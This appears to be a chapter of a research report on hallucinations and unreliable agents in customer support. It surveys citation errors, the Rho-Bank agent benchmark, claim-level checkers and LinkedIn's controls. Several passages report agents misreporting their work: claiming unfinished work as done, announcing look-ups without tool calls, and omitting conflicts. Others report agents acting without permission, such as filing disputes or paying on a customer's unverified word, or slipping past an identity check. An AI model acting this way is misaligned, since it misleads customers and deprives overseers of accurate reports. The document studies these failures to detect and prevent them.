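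The department published a corrected version in early October, and Deloitte agreed to a partial refund, according to Newsday (2025). The new version disclosed that Deloitte had used Azure OpenAI, a Microsoft service that provides OpenAI's models. Companies can use it with or without document search, so it is unknown whether retrieval was involved.

Deloitte said it had used AI only in early drafts and that human experts had reviewed the final text, according to NDTV's *Deloitte To Repay Australian Government After AI Errors Found In Official Report*. If so, the review missed references that a search for their titles should have exposed. Deloitte also wrote in the corrected version, quoted in Fortune (2025), that the changes did not affect the report's "substantive content, findings, and recommendations". If the findings rested on other evidence, as they may well have, the invented references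 had never supported them, and readers of the July version had no way to know this.

News reports differ on what was invented about the court case in Deloitte's report. Storyboard18's *Deloitte to repay Australian govt over flawed $440,000 report aided by AI* (2025) names the case as *Amato v Commonwealth* and calls it fabricated. The case is real, but the quotation was invented. A reviewer who looked up the case name would have found it and might not have checked the quotation.

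### What a reviewer has to check

A citation can fail in at least three ways, and each needs a different check.

| Problem | Example | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The source does not exist | The academic papers in Deloitte's report | Search for the source in a complete index |
| The source exists but does not say this | The quotation from *Amato* | Open the source and read the relevant passage |
| The source says this but no longer applies | A pre-2022 judgment that applies the "undue burden" standard | Look for later changes, and check which court and place the rule covers |

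Problems other than invented sources get less attention but are also common. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) cites a public tracker of 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations. In 933 of them, someone cited a real authority for a point it did not support.

Demir also tested what models do when the right authority is missing, much as it is when a research tool's search fails to find the right case. He gave them passages from court opinions with the description of a cited case's ruling removed, and asked them to choose the missing ruling from a list. In 1,670 items, he replaced the correct ruling with a similar one from another case, so the right choice was "none of these". Six language models still picked a ruling in 38% to 86% of those items. Jev, a model that returns probabilities instead of text, did so in 30%, but it also chose "none of these" for 26% of the questions where the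 correct ruling was available.

Software can do some of the checking. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) tested AI agents on excerpts from legal briefs, half of which contained planted errors, and on case summaries written by language models. An agent using GPT-5 found 84.4% of the errors, but only 40.8% of its flags were correct. Claude Opus 4.8 in Anthropic's Claude Code found fewer errors (62.8%), but 76.1% of its flags were correct. Wrong page numbers were the hardest to detect, and the GPT-5 agent found about half of them.

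Even a check that a source exists can wrongly flag real citations. The test included 132 correct citations that a lookup in CourtListener, a free database of US court opinions, did not find. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of them as hallucinations, while GPT-5 flagged 25.0% and confirmed many of the others elsewhere. A company would have the same problem if its checking tool could search only part of the knowledge base that the drafting agent used.

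Neither benchmark tests for sources that no longer apply. Liu and colleagues sort citation errors into five kinds, from non-existent cases to misrepresented rulings, but none covers a real case that a later court has overruled. They note that CourtListener does not record whether a case is still good law. HalluHard's judge would pass an accurate description of an overruled case, because the source exists and supports the claim. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) proposes a broader test, in which the cited authority must also fit the jurisdiction, the date and the court hearing the case.

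For a company's own policies, the corresponding details are when a rule took effect, which customers it covers and whether another page has replaced it. A reviewer can check these details only if the knowledge base records them.

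## A simulated bank: agents that must search policies and act on accounts

The legal research tools only wrote answers, but many support agents also change customers' records, so a misread policy can lead to a wrong refund or a wrongly closed account as well as a wrong answer. In *τ-Knowledge*, Shi, Zytek and colleagues (2026) tested agents on both jobs at once in a fictional bank called Rho-Bank. The best agent completed about a quarter of the tasks in one attempt.

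### How the test works

Rho-Bank's knowledge base has 698 documents, or about 195,000 tokens. Some describe products, such as savings accounts and credit cards, and others are internal procedures for staff. Language models wrote most of the text from a structured list of products and rules, and people helped edit it. On average, each of the 97 tasks requires information from 18.6 documents and takes 9.5 tool calls. The longest takes 33 calls.

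The agent starts with 14 tools. The documents mention 51 more, whose names contain random digits, such as "close_bank_account_7392", so the agent can't close an account until it finds the document that names the tool.

Another language model plays the customer, following a script that sets out what to reveal and when. Two annotators checked 194 conversations and found only four in which the simulated customer made a mistake that could have caused a competent agent to fail.

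In one task, a customer asks to close a credit card because the annual fee is too high. The bank's procedure for such requests has four steps:

1. Check that nothing prevents closure, such as a pending dispute or an unpaid balance. The agent should find that the customer owes $75 and, with permission, pay it from the customer's checking account.
2. Check whether the bank has recorded a reason for closing this card in the past year. If it has, make no offer and close the card.
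3. Ask why the customer wants to leave, and log the reason.
4. Respond to that reason. Someone who objects to the fee and has been a customer for at least two years should get an offer to waive it for a year.

This customer has had the card for three years. In the script, the customer accepts the waiver but never asks for it, so the agent has to find the offer in the documents.

When the conversation ends, software compares the bank's records with those a correct solution would have produced. The agent gets no credit if even one change is missing or unwanted.

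### One success or four in a row

Shi and colleagues report their results as pass^k, the probability that an agent completes a task in all of k independent attempts. If the agent's chance of completing task i is p_i, then

pass^k = the average of (p_i)^k over all tasks

With k = 1, this is the ordinary success rate. Higher values of k measure consistency, which matters to a bank because many customers make the same request and each needs the right result.

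GPT-5.2, at its high reasoning setting, had the best pass^1, 25.5%. Its pass^4 would also have been 25.5% if it had always solved the same quarter of the tasks and no others, but only about 0.4% (0.255^4) if every attempt at every task had had a 25.5% chance of success. The actual figure was 9.3%, so the model could do a few tasks reliably and many others only some of the time. With a different search method, the same model had the highest pass^4 of any agent, 13.4%, or 13 of the 97 tasks.

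### With the right documents supplied

Shi and colleagues also ran the test with exactly the necessary documents in the prompt, to separate failures to find information from failures to use it. The table compares these results with those from the search method that worked best on average, in which the agent used command-line tools to explore the documents as files.

| Model | Searching for documents, pass^1 | Given the right documents, pass^1 | Given the right documents, pass^4 |
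|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24.7% | 39.7% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 20.6% | 36.3% | 19.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 22.4% | 33.8% | 19.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 15.7% | 33.3% | 13.4% |
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning | 25.5% | 32.7% | 18.6% |
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 11.6% | 15.7% | 6.2% |

Even with the right documents, the best model completed only 39.7% of the tasks. Having those documents cut Claude Opus 4.5's failure rate by about a fifth, from about 75% to 60%, and that of GPT-5.2 with high reasoning by about a tenth.

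Leung and colleagues, by contrast, found that about three in four wrong answers started before the writing stage. Their system answered single questions, whereas the bank's agents have to get a series of actions right. If each task took 9.5 calls and an agent had an independent 90% chance of getting each call right, it would complete only about 37% of tasks. Better search alone would therefore help a company less if its agent also acts on accounts.

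Putting the whole knowledge base in the prompt worked worse than searching it. GPT-5.2 did best with the whole knowledge base, completing about 12% of tasks, but it completed 25.5% by searching and 32.7% when given only the right documents. The prompt contained the needed text in both the 12% and 32.7% results, so the hundreds of irrelevant documents must have caused the drop. With no documents, the models completed about 2% of tasks at most.

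Finding more of the right documents did not always lead to better results. With one search method, Claude Opus 4.5 retrieved 57% of the documents it needed and completed 18.3% of the tasks, while GPT-5.2 retrieved 43% and completed 23.5%. But when GPT-5.2 explored the files, it typically took just over three minutes to reply, compared with 21 seconds for Claude, and few customers would wait that long in a live chat.

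### Four kinds of failure

Shi and colleagues had language models explain the failed attempts, then grouped the explanations. The four kinds of failure they describe make up a little under half of the total, and the shares are approximate.

The largest group, about 23%, involved poor searching and unjustified assumptions. One customer asked which account had the highest referral bonus, without saying what type. Many agents assumed the customer meant credit cards and recommended several, although the documents also covered referral bonuses for other accounts.

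Products that affect one another caused about 14.5% of failures. One customer wanted the highest interest rate on savings. Some documents advertised a higher rate for pairing a savings account with a certain credit card, and many agents recommended that combination. But other savings accounts had base rates high enough to beat the promotion. Each figure in the agent's recommendation could be accurate, and only the claim that it was the best option would be false. As with the washing machine refusal, checking the answer against the retrieved pages would miss the error unless those pages included the better account.

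About 5% of failures came from doing things in the wrong order. The bank automatically rejects a request for a higher credit limit while a dispute is pending, so when a customer wants both, the agent has to plan the sequence. Many agents handled the requests in the order the customer made them. In a harder task, the customer asks the agent to close a savings account, open a business account, close a checking account and open a new savings account, in that order. Closing any account first makes the customer ineligible for the new business account. The new savings account requires a checking account that is at least 14 days old, and closing the older checking account leaves only one that is 12 days old. The agent has to open both new accounts before closing the old ones and explain why.

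In about 4% of failures, the agent believed the customer over the bank's records. In one case, the agent opened a dispute and the system replied that it was under review. The customer then said that all the disputes had been approved and asked for the money, and many agents paid it without checking.

A customer's false statement can also make an agent more careful, depending on what it concerns. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) tested agents on requests that conflicted with a tool's output. In one set of tasks, a user asked to deactivate a colleague's account, and the tool reported that the colleague was assigned to a project. Agents went ahead 67% of the time when the user didn't mention projects, but 28% when the user said the colleague had none. In another set, a user asked to cancel a reservation and the tool found two. When the user said there was only one, the rate at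 which agents went ahead rose from 65% to 78%.

The agents often did not tell the user about the conflict. When the researchers made the action reversible, 12 agents went ahead despite the tool's output, and 11 of them mentioned the conflict in at most half of those cases. A reply such as "I have cancelled your reservation" can be true and still omit that there was a second reservation.

### What the pass rate leaves out

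An agent can fail a task without making an unsupported claim. For example, it would fail if it closed the credit card as the customer asked but didn't offer the waiver, even if it said nothing false. *τ-knowledge*, an update from Sierra, the company behind the benchmark, reports that many models make all the expected changes and then add others without permission, such as filing a fraud dispute when replacing a card. An agent that does this also fails, even if it describes exactly what it did.

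An agent could also quote a customer the wrong fee and pass if it made the right changes, because the software checks the bank's records and not the agent's messages. The 25.5% success rate therefore doesn't measure how often customers would receive false information.

Only two of the 97 tasks check for invented information, so the test also provides little evidence of how agents behave when the answer is missing. Sierra found that the strongest agents kept searching whenever the customer mentioned something new, while the weakest searched once at the start. In the Minecraft test by Thakur and colleagues, however, further searching made models more likely to answer unanswerable questions. This apparent conflict may arise because the bank's documents nearly always contain the answer, so continued searching improves an agent's score and inventing information rarely lowers it.

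Results from CAR-bench, which scores ordinary tasks and hallucination tests separately, suggest that an agent that is better at ordinary tasks can be more prone to hallucinate. On the benchmark's *Dev Set Leaderboard*, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 80% of the ordinary tasks in all three attempts, compared with 66% for GPT-5. On the tasks that test for hallucination, Claude scored 48% and GPT-5 scored 60%.

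### False reports of completed work

An agent that acts on accounts also has to tell the customer what it did. In the simplest kind of false report, the agent claims an action it never took, but agents also exaggerate the results of actions they took.

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) examines this in software development. Of the unfaithful claims it classifies, 235 (69.3%) overstated the work's success. In 110 of those, the agent presented unfinished work as complete. In another 71, it promised that the software would behave a certain way under a condition the code did not handle.

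In one case, an agent raised a service's default limit on search results from 100 to 20,000, then told the user to refresh the page and "see all HIGH+CRITICAL findings". But the page still requested 100 results, which overrode the new default. Because the agent had made the change it described, a log of its actions would have supported its report, and a reviewer would have had to run the search to discover that the promised result was false.

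These percentages are shares of claims already known to be unfaithful, so they don't show how often agents make such claims. The reports in *Babysitting AI Agents* have a similar limit, but they suggest that agents also misdescribe things other than their own actions. In 3.2% of the reported failures, the agent misrepresented the state of the system it was working in, and in 3.1% it misrepresented its own tools or abilities. One user found that an agent had falsely reported changing one of 15 files.

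Customer service agents make similar mistakes. *PersonaChatBench* (2026) describes a conversation in which a customer gave a username and email address and asked about a refund. The agent, which ran on Muse Glimmer 30B, said in seven consecutive replies that it was looking up or checking the details, but it never called a tool. The customer complained that the agent had promised several times to open the account and that nothing had happened.

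Of that model's 1,452 customer service conversations, 660 (45.5%) contained no tool call. Every other model with comparable records had at most nine such conversations. The test software may have caused this by discarding tool calls that the model did make. The customer would have received the same seven false messages either way. A company could easily detect this problem by counting conversations in which the agent announces a look-up but the log contains no tool call.

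A false report is harder to detect when it concerns something the agent was supposed to avoid. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* describes an agent that recorded telling a customer about a specialised review "without revealing internal risk flags", and classes this as a false report. A supervisor who read only the agent's note would have thought that the agent had followed the policy, and would have needed to see the message to find out otherwise.

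Summaries can also hide errors in payments. *Bank-World* (2026) ran four models through 1,600 attempts at tasks in two simulated banks. In one recurring failure, the agent paid out the correct total but divided it wrongly among the recipients, so a message that gave only the total would have been accurate. In other attempts, the agent made payments while approval was still pending.

### Newer models and simpler businesses

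Scores have risen since the first results in March 2026. Sierra later tested 11 newer model variants and let each choose between several search methods. GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, completed 37.4% of tasks in one attempt (pass^1) and had a pass^4 of 20.6%. That pass^4 is about 54% higher than the best earlier one, 13.4%. Sierra describes it as more than double the earlier result because it uses 9.3%, the pass^4 of the earlier agent with the best pass^1.

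GPT-5.5 also averaged 9.1 searches per task, compared with 19.4 for GPT-5.2, because its queries were more precise. In one example from Sierra, a customer became frustrated partway through, and GPT-5.5 looked up the bank's rules on handing customers over to a person, while weaker models carried on as before.

Three models have since passed 50%. Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, which uses a newer version of the same test, lists Qwen3.8 Max at 51.3%, Grok 4.6 at 50.7% and Muse Spark 1.3 at 50.5%. These scores aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones because in August 2026 Artificial Analysis adopted revised tasks and a grader that no longer wrongly marked down some agents that had recovered from a problem. Some of the original failures may therefore have been faults in the test. An older test in the same family, in which an agent handles airline bookings, also has faults.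 Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)* reports that 24 of its 50 tasks have known problems, such as incorrect answer keys.

In September 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced the banking test in its main index with one that covers 657 workflows in areas such as finance, sales and customer support. GPT-6 Astra finished every part of a workflow without breaking a rule in 41.6% of cases, and Claude Fable 5.1 did so in 32.1%. With partial credit, GPT-6 Astra scored 68.5%. Agents based on the leading models of autumn 2026 still leave many jobs partly done, so it is important that they accurately report what remains.

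Agents will probably do better for businesses with fewer rules. In *τ^τ-Bench* (2026), language models built support agents for four businesses. The agents completed 72.8% of tasks for a retailer, 55.9% for an airline, 48.2% for a telecoms company and 5.9% for a bank. The first three businesses each have between 85 and 155 separate facts in their documents. The bank has 2,969, and a single banking task can involve up to 580 of them. The bank's score may also be low partly because the models that built the agents tended to choose cheap, familiar models to run them.

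People also find it hard to build an agent for this bank. In *AppSci-Bench*, Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues (2026) asked two people to try, with about four hours and an AI coding assistant. The two people's agents scored 9% and 21%, while agents that Claude Opus 4.8 built averaged 9%.

### Written procedures

A company could write down the procedure for agents that have trouble working out the order of steps or when to verify a customer's claim. In *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows*, Lim, Bin Sharudin and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of doing this with the standard agent in the simulated bank, using five models. The first gave the agent three "skill files" that explained in ordinary language how to run the conversation, follow banking procedures and search the documents. The second used program code to divide the conversation into phases and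 limit what the agent could do in each.

On average, neither method raised the success rate, and the code lowered it for four of the five models. The effect of the skill files depended on whether the agents had to search for documents. Among tasks that only one of the two agents solved, the agent with skill files solved 42.4% when both had exactly the right documents, and 62.7% when both had to search, as a real agent always does. The files seem to help by supplying instructions that the search missed.

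The skill files also made the details of agents' account changes more accurate in all ten combinations of model and document access. Agents did not complete more tasks as a result, probably because a typical task requires eight correct changes and one error is enough to fail.

Moving a safety check produced the clearest improvement. Rho-Bank's agents must verify a customer's identity before changing anything. The version with phases was meant to enforce this, but an agent could get past the check when the code misidentified the conversation's phase. Lim and colleagues then attached the check to the tools that change records, so those tools would not work until the agent had logged a successful verification. This eliminated unauthorised changes (0 of 467) without lowering the success rate.

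A company could treat reports of completed actions in the same way. It could block any message that says "I have booked a courier" unless the booking tool has returned a confirmation, instead of instructing the agent to be truthful about bookings. That would prevent reports of bookings that never happened, but it would not catch a courier booked for the wrong day.

### Learning from feedback

Written procedures cover only the problems that someone has anticipated. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) tested whether an agent could write its own rules after each conversation and use them later. They work for The Memory Company and were testing its product, Spark.

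The agent attempted each of the 97 tasks four times. In one version, it received only a success or failure result after each attempt. In another, it also received the correct sequence of actions after a failure. The model itself did not change, but the agent then stored one rule, in the form "when this happens, do that", which it could search for in later conversations.

Given only the verdict, an agent using Mistral Large succeeded 1.6 times as often as the same agent without a memory. Given corrections, it succeeded 2.6 times as often and solved 22 of the 84 tasks that it had never solved before. Corrections raised Claude Sonnet 5's success rate from 24.8% to 39.7%.

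An agent that writes its own rules could also store an invented one and repeat it to every later customer. To guard against this, Tablan and colleagues let the agent store rules only after the conversation had ended, when it knew the result. If it had failed and received no correction, they let it record what to avoid but not what to do instead, because it had no evidence of the right answer.

The gains are probably larger than a company would see. The agent repeated the same tasks, so a rule from the first attempt could fit the second perfectly, whereas real requests vary. The verdicts and corrections were also always right because they came from the benchmark's answer key. Tablan and colleagues suggest that in practice a customer's confirmation that a problem is solved could serve as the verdict. But a customer who believes a false answer may also confirm that the problem is solved, and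 the agent would then keep the approach that produced that answer.

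## Checking and repairing a draft claim by claim

A company can also catch errors in the agent's draft before it is sent. Software compares each claim with the documents, then removes or corrects the claims they don't support. This catches many errors, but it also flags many correct claims, and automatic repairs can make an accurate message worse.

### The procedure

Suppose the agent has drafted this reply about the washing machine: "Your WM-500 has a 120-day return window because you are a Gold member. We charge a $40 restocking fee." A claim-level check has five steps:

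1. **Split the draft into claims.** One sentence often contains several. *FECT* (2025), a study of contact-centre transcripts, splits "Customer was annoyed about slow delivery" into four: there was a delivery, it was slow, the customer was annoyed, and the slow delivery was the reason. The fourth is necessary because the other three would still be true if the customer was annoyed about the price.
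2. **Find evidence for each claim**, either in the passages the agent used or through a new search.
3. **Decide whether the evidence supports the claim.** Usually a model gives a score, and the company sets the threshold for passing.
4. **Keep the claim or repair it.** A repair can delete the claim, replace it with text from the source, or rewrite it.
5. **Check the repaired text**, because a repair can add a new error.

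In this draft, the restocking fee should fail the third step because none of the shop's pages mentions one. HHEM gives a whole summary one score, so it could not identify the fee as the problem.

How a draft is split into claims affects every later step. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) trained a small model to do the splitting. A separate checker judged the resulting claims more accurately, on average, than claims produced by much larger models without that training. The checker's balanced accuracy was still only 71.4%.

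The fifth step is also necessary because rewriting can introduce errors. *FinGround* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) describes a system that checks and rewrites answers about company accounts. Rewriting introduced an error in 4.1% of the 300 repaired claims examined.

### Delete, replace or rewrite

*Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) compared the three kinds of repair on the same answers, taken from the test portion of RAGTruth, the human-labelled collection that Tamber and colleagues also used. A detector flagged 916 of the 2,700 responses in that portion. Human annotators had found unsupported content in 740 of the flagged responses and none in the other 176.

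The researchers split the 916 answers into 7,926 claims. Qwen-2.5-32B, a model from Alibaba, read each claim with its full source and estimated the probability that the source supported it. The 3,014 claims that scored below 0.5 went to repair, by one of three methods:

- **Deletion** removed the claim.
- **Replacement** tried the piece of source text that overlapped most with the claim, and deleted the claim if that text failed a check.
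- **Rewriting** asked a smaller model for a corrected version. If that failed the check, the system tried replacement and then deletion.

The check rejected any new text containing a number, date or name that was not in the source. Qwen also had to score the text as supported.

| Original claim | Relevant source text | Replacement | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| "She was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison." | Gives the possible sentence but not the arrest date | "She could be sentenced to 15 years in prison." | "She could face 15 years in prison." |
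| "Scroll down to the Default browser section." | Calls it the "Web browser" section | The source's own wording of step 4 | "Scroll down to see the Web browser section." |
| "The ambiance is classy and casual, with upscale and trendy elements." | Criticises the menu | "Additionally, the menu is too scattered and overwhelming." | "The ambiance is classy and casual." |

In the first example, deletion would have removed the correct prison sentence along with the unsupported date. Both other methods kept the correct half.

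In the third, replacement swapped a claim about the restaurant's atmosphere for a complaint about its menu. The new sentence is grounded and nearly as long as the old one, so it counts as retained text even though the original meaning is gone. A support agent could similarly replace a wrong delivery date with an accurate sentence about returns.

Three model judges then labelled each answer by whether it contained unsupported content. The table shows by how many percentage points each method reduced the share of answers with unsupported content.

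| Method | Claims kept or repaired | Reduction, Qwen-2.5-32B as judge | Reduction, Llama-3.1-70B as judge | Reduction, Gemma-2-27B as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 62.0% | 39.2 | 26.1 | 4.3 |
| Replacement | 71.6% | 31.7 | 22.3 | 2.8 |
| Rewriting | 79.3% | 28.4 | 20.9 | 1.5 |

Every judge ranked the methods in the same order. Deletion left the fewest errors but kept only 64.3% of the text, while rewriting kept 80.1% and left the most errors. Mulakkayala and colleagues did not ask people which version was more useful, so their results don't show which method a company should choose.

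The size of the improvement depends almost entirely on which model judges the answers. For rewriting, it was more than 18 times as large under Qwen as under Gemma. Gemma flagged unsupported content in about 99% of the original answers and 98% of the rewritten ones, so it could hardly register any improvement. Of the answers that annotators considered clean, Gemma rated only 2.3% as clean and Qwen only 25.6%.

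Qwen's figures may overstate how well the repairs worked, because the same model also selected the claims to repair and approved the new text. If it missed an error while checking, it was likely to miss it again when judging the results. A company that tests its own system should therefore use a different model to judge the results and have people label a sample.

### What a claimed reduction leaves out

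Vendors often advertise a percentage reduction in hallucinations. From this one experiment, a vendor could claim a reduction of 42% with deletion and the Qwen judge, 30% with rewriting and the same judge, or about 1.5% with rewriting and Gemma. As Mulakkayala and colleagues point out, a system can also always improve its score by deleting more of each answer.

Guo and colleagues report that FinGround produced 78% fewer unsupported claims than GPT-4o, but FinGround also had a better search. On one of the three question sets, 18.6% of GPT-4o's claims were unsupported with its original search, and 11.3% were unsupported with FinGround's search. The rate for FinGround itself was 3.6%, so better search accounted for nearly half of the improvement on that set.

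The answers were also only slightly more accurate, scoring between 1.2 and 2.7 points higher than GPT-4o's on the three question sets. When the researchers made FinGround delete unsupported claims instead of rewriting them, its accuracy fell by about 5 to 10 points but its hallucination rates stayed the same, so a buyer who saw only those rates would have missed the difference.

In *Zero Hallucination, by Construction*, Răduță, Velicu and colleagues (2026) describe a system from their company, FlowX.AI. They use "zero hallucination" to mean that the system should stop errors from reaching users unnoticed, and they accept that some will still get through. To test one part of the design, they scored RAGTruth responses by how well the values in them matched the source. Withholding the worst-scoring half raised the share of responses without hallucinations from 65.1% to 76.0%, so about a quarter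 of the responses that passed still contained one. They report no measured error rate for the full product, which also uses a model judge and may do better.

### The arithmetic of false alarms

Qwen, the checker in the repair study, flagged more correct claims than unsupported ones. Among the 6,921 claims that Mulakkayala and colleagues could match to human annotations, Qwen flagged 1,035 of the 1,206 unsupported claims (85.8%). It also flagged 1,549 claims that the annotators had not marked, so only 40.1% of its flags were right.

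As a result, the system edited 83.5% of the 176 answers that annotators had considered clean. When it repaired answers by deleting claims, each edited answer in this group lost 2.7 claims on average. A more lenient threshold, flagging only claims with a support score below 0.1, would have prevented 451 false alarms but missed 83 more errors.

False alarms are a bigger problem in ordinary drafts, which contain fewer errors than these preselected answers. If 30 of 1,000 claims are unsupported, a checker that catches 80% of those but wrongly flags 5% of the rest will flag 24 unsupported claims and about 49 supported ones.

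| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claims | 24 | 6 | 30 |
| Supported claims | about 48 | about 922 | 970 |

Only about a third of the flagged claims are unsupported. Deleting every flagged claim would cut the share of unsupported claims from 3% to about 0.6%, but would remove two supported claims for every unsupported one.

The check has a larger effect on whole messages than on single claims. If each message has 12 claims and errors are independent, about 31% of messages contain an unsupported claim before the check and 7% after it. But about 59% of messages would have at least one flag, so a company that wanted an employee to review every flagged message would need employees to read more than half of its messages.

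As drafting models improve and make fewer unsupported claims, a larger share of the checker's flags are false alarms. If only 10 of 1,000 claims were unsupported, the same checker would catch 8 of them and raise about 50 false alarms, so only about one flag in seven would be correct. Employees who see mostly false alarms may start to dismiss every flag.

### Small specialised checkers

Checking every claim with a large model can be slow and expensive, so several groups have trained small models for this one task. *HalluGuard* (Bergeron, Buhnila and colleagues, 2025) presents a checker with 4 billion parameters, small enough for a company to run on its own servers. The checker reads a document and a claim, labels the claim as grounded or hallucinated, and writes a justification that cites the document.

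To train HalluGuard, the researchers had a larger model write a supported or unsupported claim for each of about 86,000 web documents. Two other models, one large and one very small, then labelled each claim and gave reasons. The researchers removed the large model's responses that were wrong or that other models rated inferior, then trained HalluGuard to prefer the remaining ones over the small model's.

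On RAGTruth claims, HalluGuard caught 984 of 1,266 hallucinations (77.7%) and correctly passed 13,649 of 15,045 grounded claims (90.7%). It wrongly flagged the other 1,396 grounded claims, so about 41% of its flags were correct. In the example of 1,000 claims with 30 errors, a checker with these rates would catch 23 errors and raise about 90 false alarms. Bergeron and colleagues recommend using HalluGuard to support human decisions, always with human oversight.

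HalluGuard's balanced accuracy on RAGTruth was 84.0%, matching a specialised checker nearly twice its size. On a wider benchmark, LLM-AggreFact, it averaged 75.7% across all 11 datasets, close to GPT-4o's 75.9%. HalluGuard writes out its reasoning before it answers, and without that step its score on RAGTruth fell by 21.8 points.

Newer checkers are somewhat better. *ThinknCheck* (2026) describes one with only 1 billion parameters that averages 78.1% on the same benchmark. *GauntletScore* (2026) reported in November that its own system averaged 79.5%, level with the best published model. On RAGTruth, the two checkers scored 87.8% and 90.5% respectively. The hypothetical checker above has a balanced accuracy of 87.5%, so its false alarms are roughly what a company could expect from one of the best current systems.

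A checker's average score can hide large differences between kinds of text. The GauntletScore system scored 89.3% on one set of long answers but only 60.0% on ExpertQA, a set of questions from experts, where guessing would give 50%. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (2026) compared the specialised model Jev with Astra, a leading general model. Their overall scores were only 0.6 points apart, but on ExpertQA Jev scored 60.5% and Astra 46.1%, while on a set of news summaries Jev scored 48.7% and Astra 68.8%. Each dataset had only about 45 claims, so the individual scores are rough. A company would still learn more by testing a checker on its own labelled drafts than by comparing leaderboard averages.

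### Checking prices, dates and names against records

Software can check some claims without a language model. For example, it can compare the figure in "You paid $899" with the order record. These rule-based checks are fast and give the same result every time, but they work much better on structured records than on ordinary prose.

Răduță and colleagues measured the difference on RAGTruth. They used rules to find exact or near matches between values in the response and the source, and to check whether sums added up.

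| Type of writing | Responses with hallucinations that the rules caught | Flags that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Text from structured records | 95.2% | 65.4% |
| Answers to questions | 91.2% | 20.7% |
| Summaries | 47.5% | 26.6% |

Overall, model judges separated good responses from bad ones much better than rules did. Averaging the two sets of scores did not help. It may be better to use each method for the claims it suits, as FinGround does. FinGround classifies each claim by type and recalculates figures such as profit margins from the cells of the source table.

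The software that runs an agent's tools can keep the record. In *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, Basu (2026) had that software create a signed receipt for every tool call, listing details such as names, prices and the number of results. The model can't forge a receipt because it doesn't have the signing key.

Basu tested the system on 1,800 scenarios, 1,200 of which contained a deliberately inserted error. Comparing the agent's reply with the receipts caught 94.2% of invented tool calls, 89.1% of wrong facts and 87.6% of wrong counts, with false alarms on 4% of the correct replies. Matching simple text patterns caught only 35% of all errors. Real errors may be less obvious than inserted ones, so the system would probably catch a smaller share of them.

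Rule-based checks can also be too literal. In *VERITYGATE*, Gupta (2026) had models explain credit card recommendations and list the figures, names and evidence behind each claim. Software then compared the lists with the system's records. It rejected "2400.0" because the record had "2400.00". The majority of three human raters agreed with the software on only half of 24 sampled claims. The software could also pass a false claim if the model left the relevant detail off its list, because it checked only the list, not the prose.

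Rule-based checks miss errors that no rule covers. *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (2026) warns that a check for currency symbols would find an invented "USD 1.3 billion" but not an invented "3.3 billion". *FinVerBench* (2026) tested a checker with 15 accounting rules. The checker caught every mismatch between linked financial statements, which its rules covered, but only 31% of arithmetic errors. With strict thresholds, the size of an error made almost no difference to whether the checker caught it.

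A value can also appear in the source with a different meaning. A draft that promises a 90-day return window would pass a simple search for "90 days" if the page gave 90 days as the warranty period. *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tries to detect such coincidences by removing the strongest piece of evidence and changing details such as punctuation. If the claim's support score then drops sharply, the match was probably superficial. This test could also penalise a correct claim that only one passage supports, which is common for company policies.

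Despite these limits, checking a draft against records can be more reliable than having people review it without them. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) compared a rule-based checker with the majority verdict of three annotators. The two disagreed on 18 of 85 agent runs. The tools' correct outputs supported the checker in 16 of the 18 and the annotators in none. In eight of the 18, the agent had described a plausible result without using any tool. The annotators could not tell, because they had seen only a description of each task. An employee who reviews a draft without opening the order record has the same problem.

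### Errors that pass every check

A claim-level check can't detect an error in the source, such as an outdated refund policy. Basu's receipts have the same weakness, because a receipt can be valid even when the tool returned wrong data. *Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy* (2026) describes an agent that answers questions about business data and checks each answer against two sets of rules. The rules rejected none of 140 queries known to be correct, but 14 of the 86 answers that passed during development were wrong. Both sets of rules used the same definitions of business measures, so both could miss a mistake in a definition.

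The check also cannot detect a missing exception, so it would pass the wrongful refusal of the washing machine return. Searching again for evidence might not help, because the query "returns within 90 days" would probably find the same general page. It would be better to search for information that could change the answer, such as "exceptions to the return period for major appliances".

In a four-week trial of FinGround, 24 financial analysts found 27 hallucinations that the system had missed. Of these, 56% involved calculations that needed figures from outside the retrieved passages.

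A repair can introduce an error by removing a condition from a correct rule. Suppose a draft correctly says, "Major appliances have a 120-day return window. This applies only to Gold and Platinum members who spent over $500." If the checker wrongly flags the second sentence and deletes it, the message offers 120 days to everyone. Checking the remaining sentence again might not catch this, because the product catalogue does list a 120-day window for major appliances. A company could reduce this risk by treating a rule and its conditions as one claim, so that the software keeps or removes them together.

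## LinkedIn's support agent: controls in a working service

Checking each draft won't show that a help page is out of date, or that last week's prompt change made the agent worse. A service that runs for months needs other controls for those problems. *Self-evolving Agentic Customer Support System at LinkedIn* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, August 2026) describes how LinkedIn built its support agent around such controls. It also reports an offline test in which under 0.1% of the agent's responses contained an unsupported claim, but the test was too small to establish a rate that low.

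### Documents, prompts and releases

The agent answers from LinkedIn's help articles, learning content and product documentation. At each refresh, software splits and indexes the pages again and labels every document with its product, language and snapshot date. A pointer then directs the search to the newest snapshot. Old pages no longer appear in the results but stay in storage, so the company can reconstruct what the agent could have retrieved on a given day. Air Canada never showed the tribunal this information about its own chatbot.

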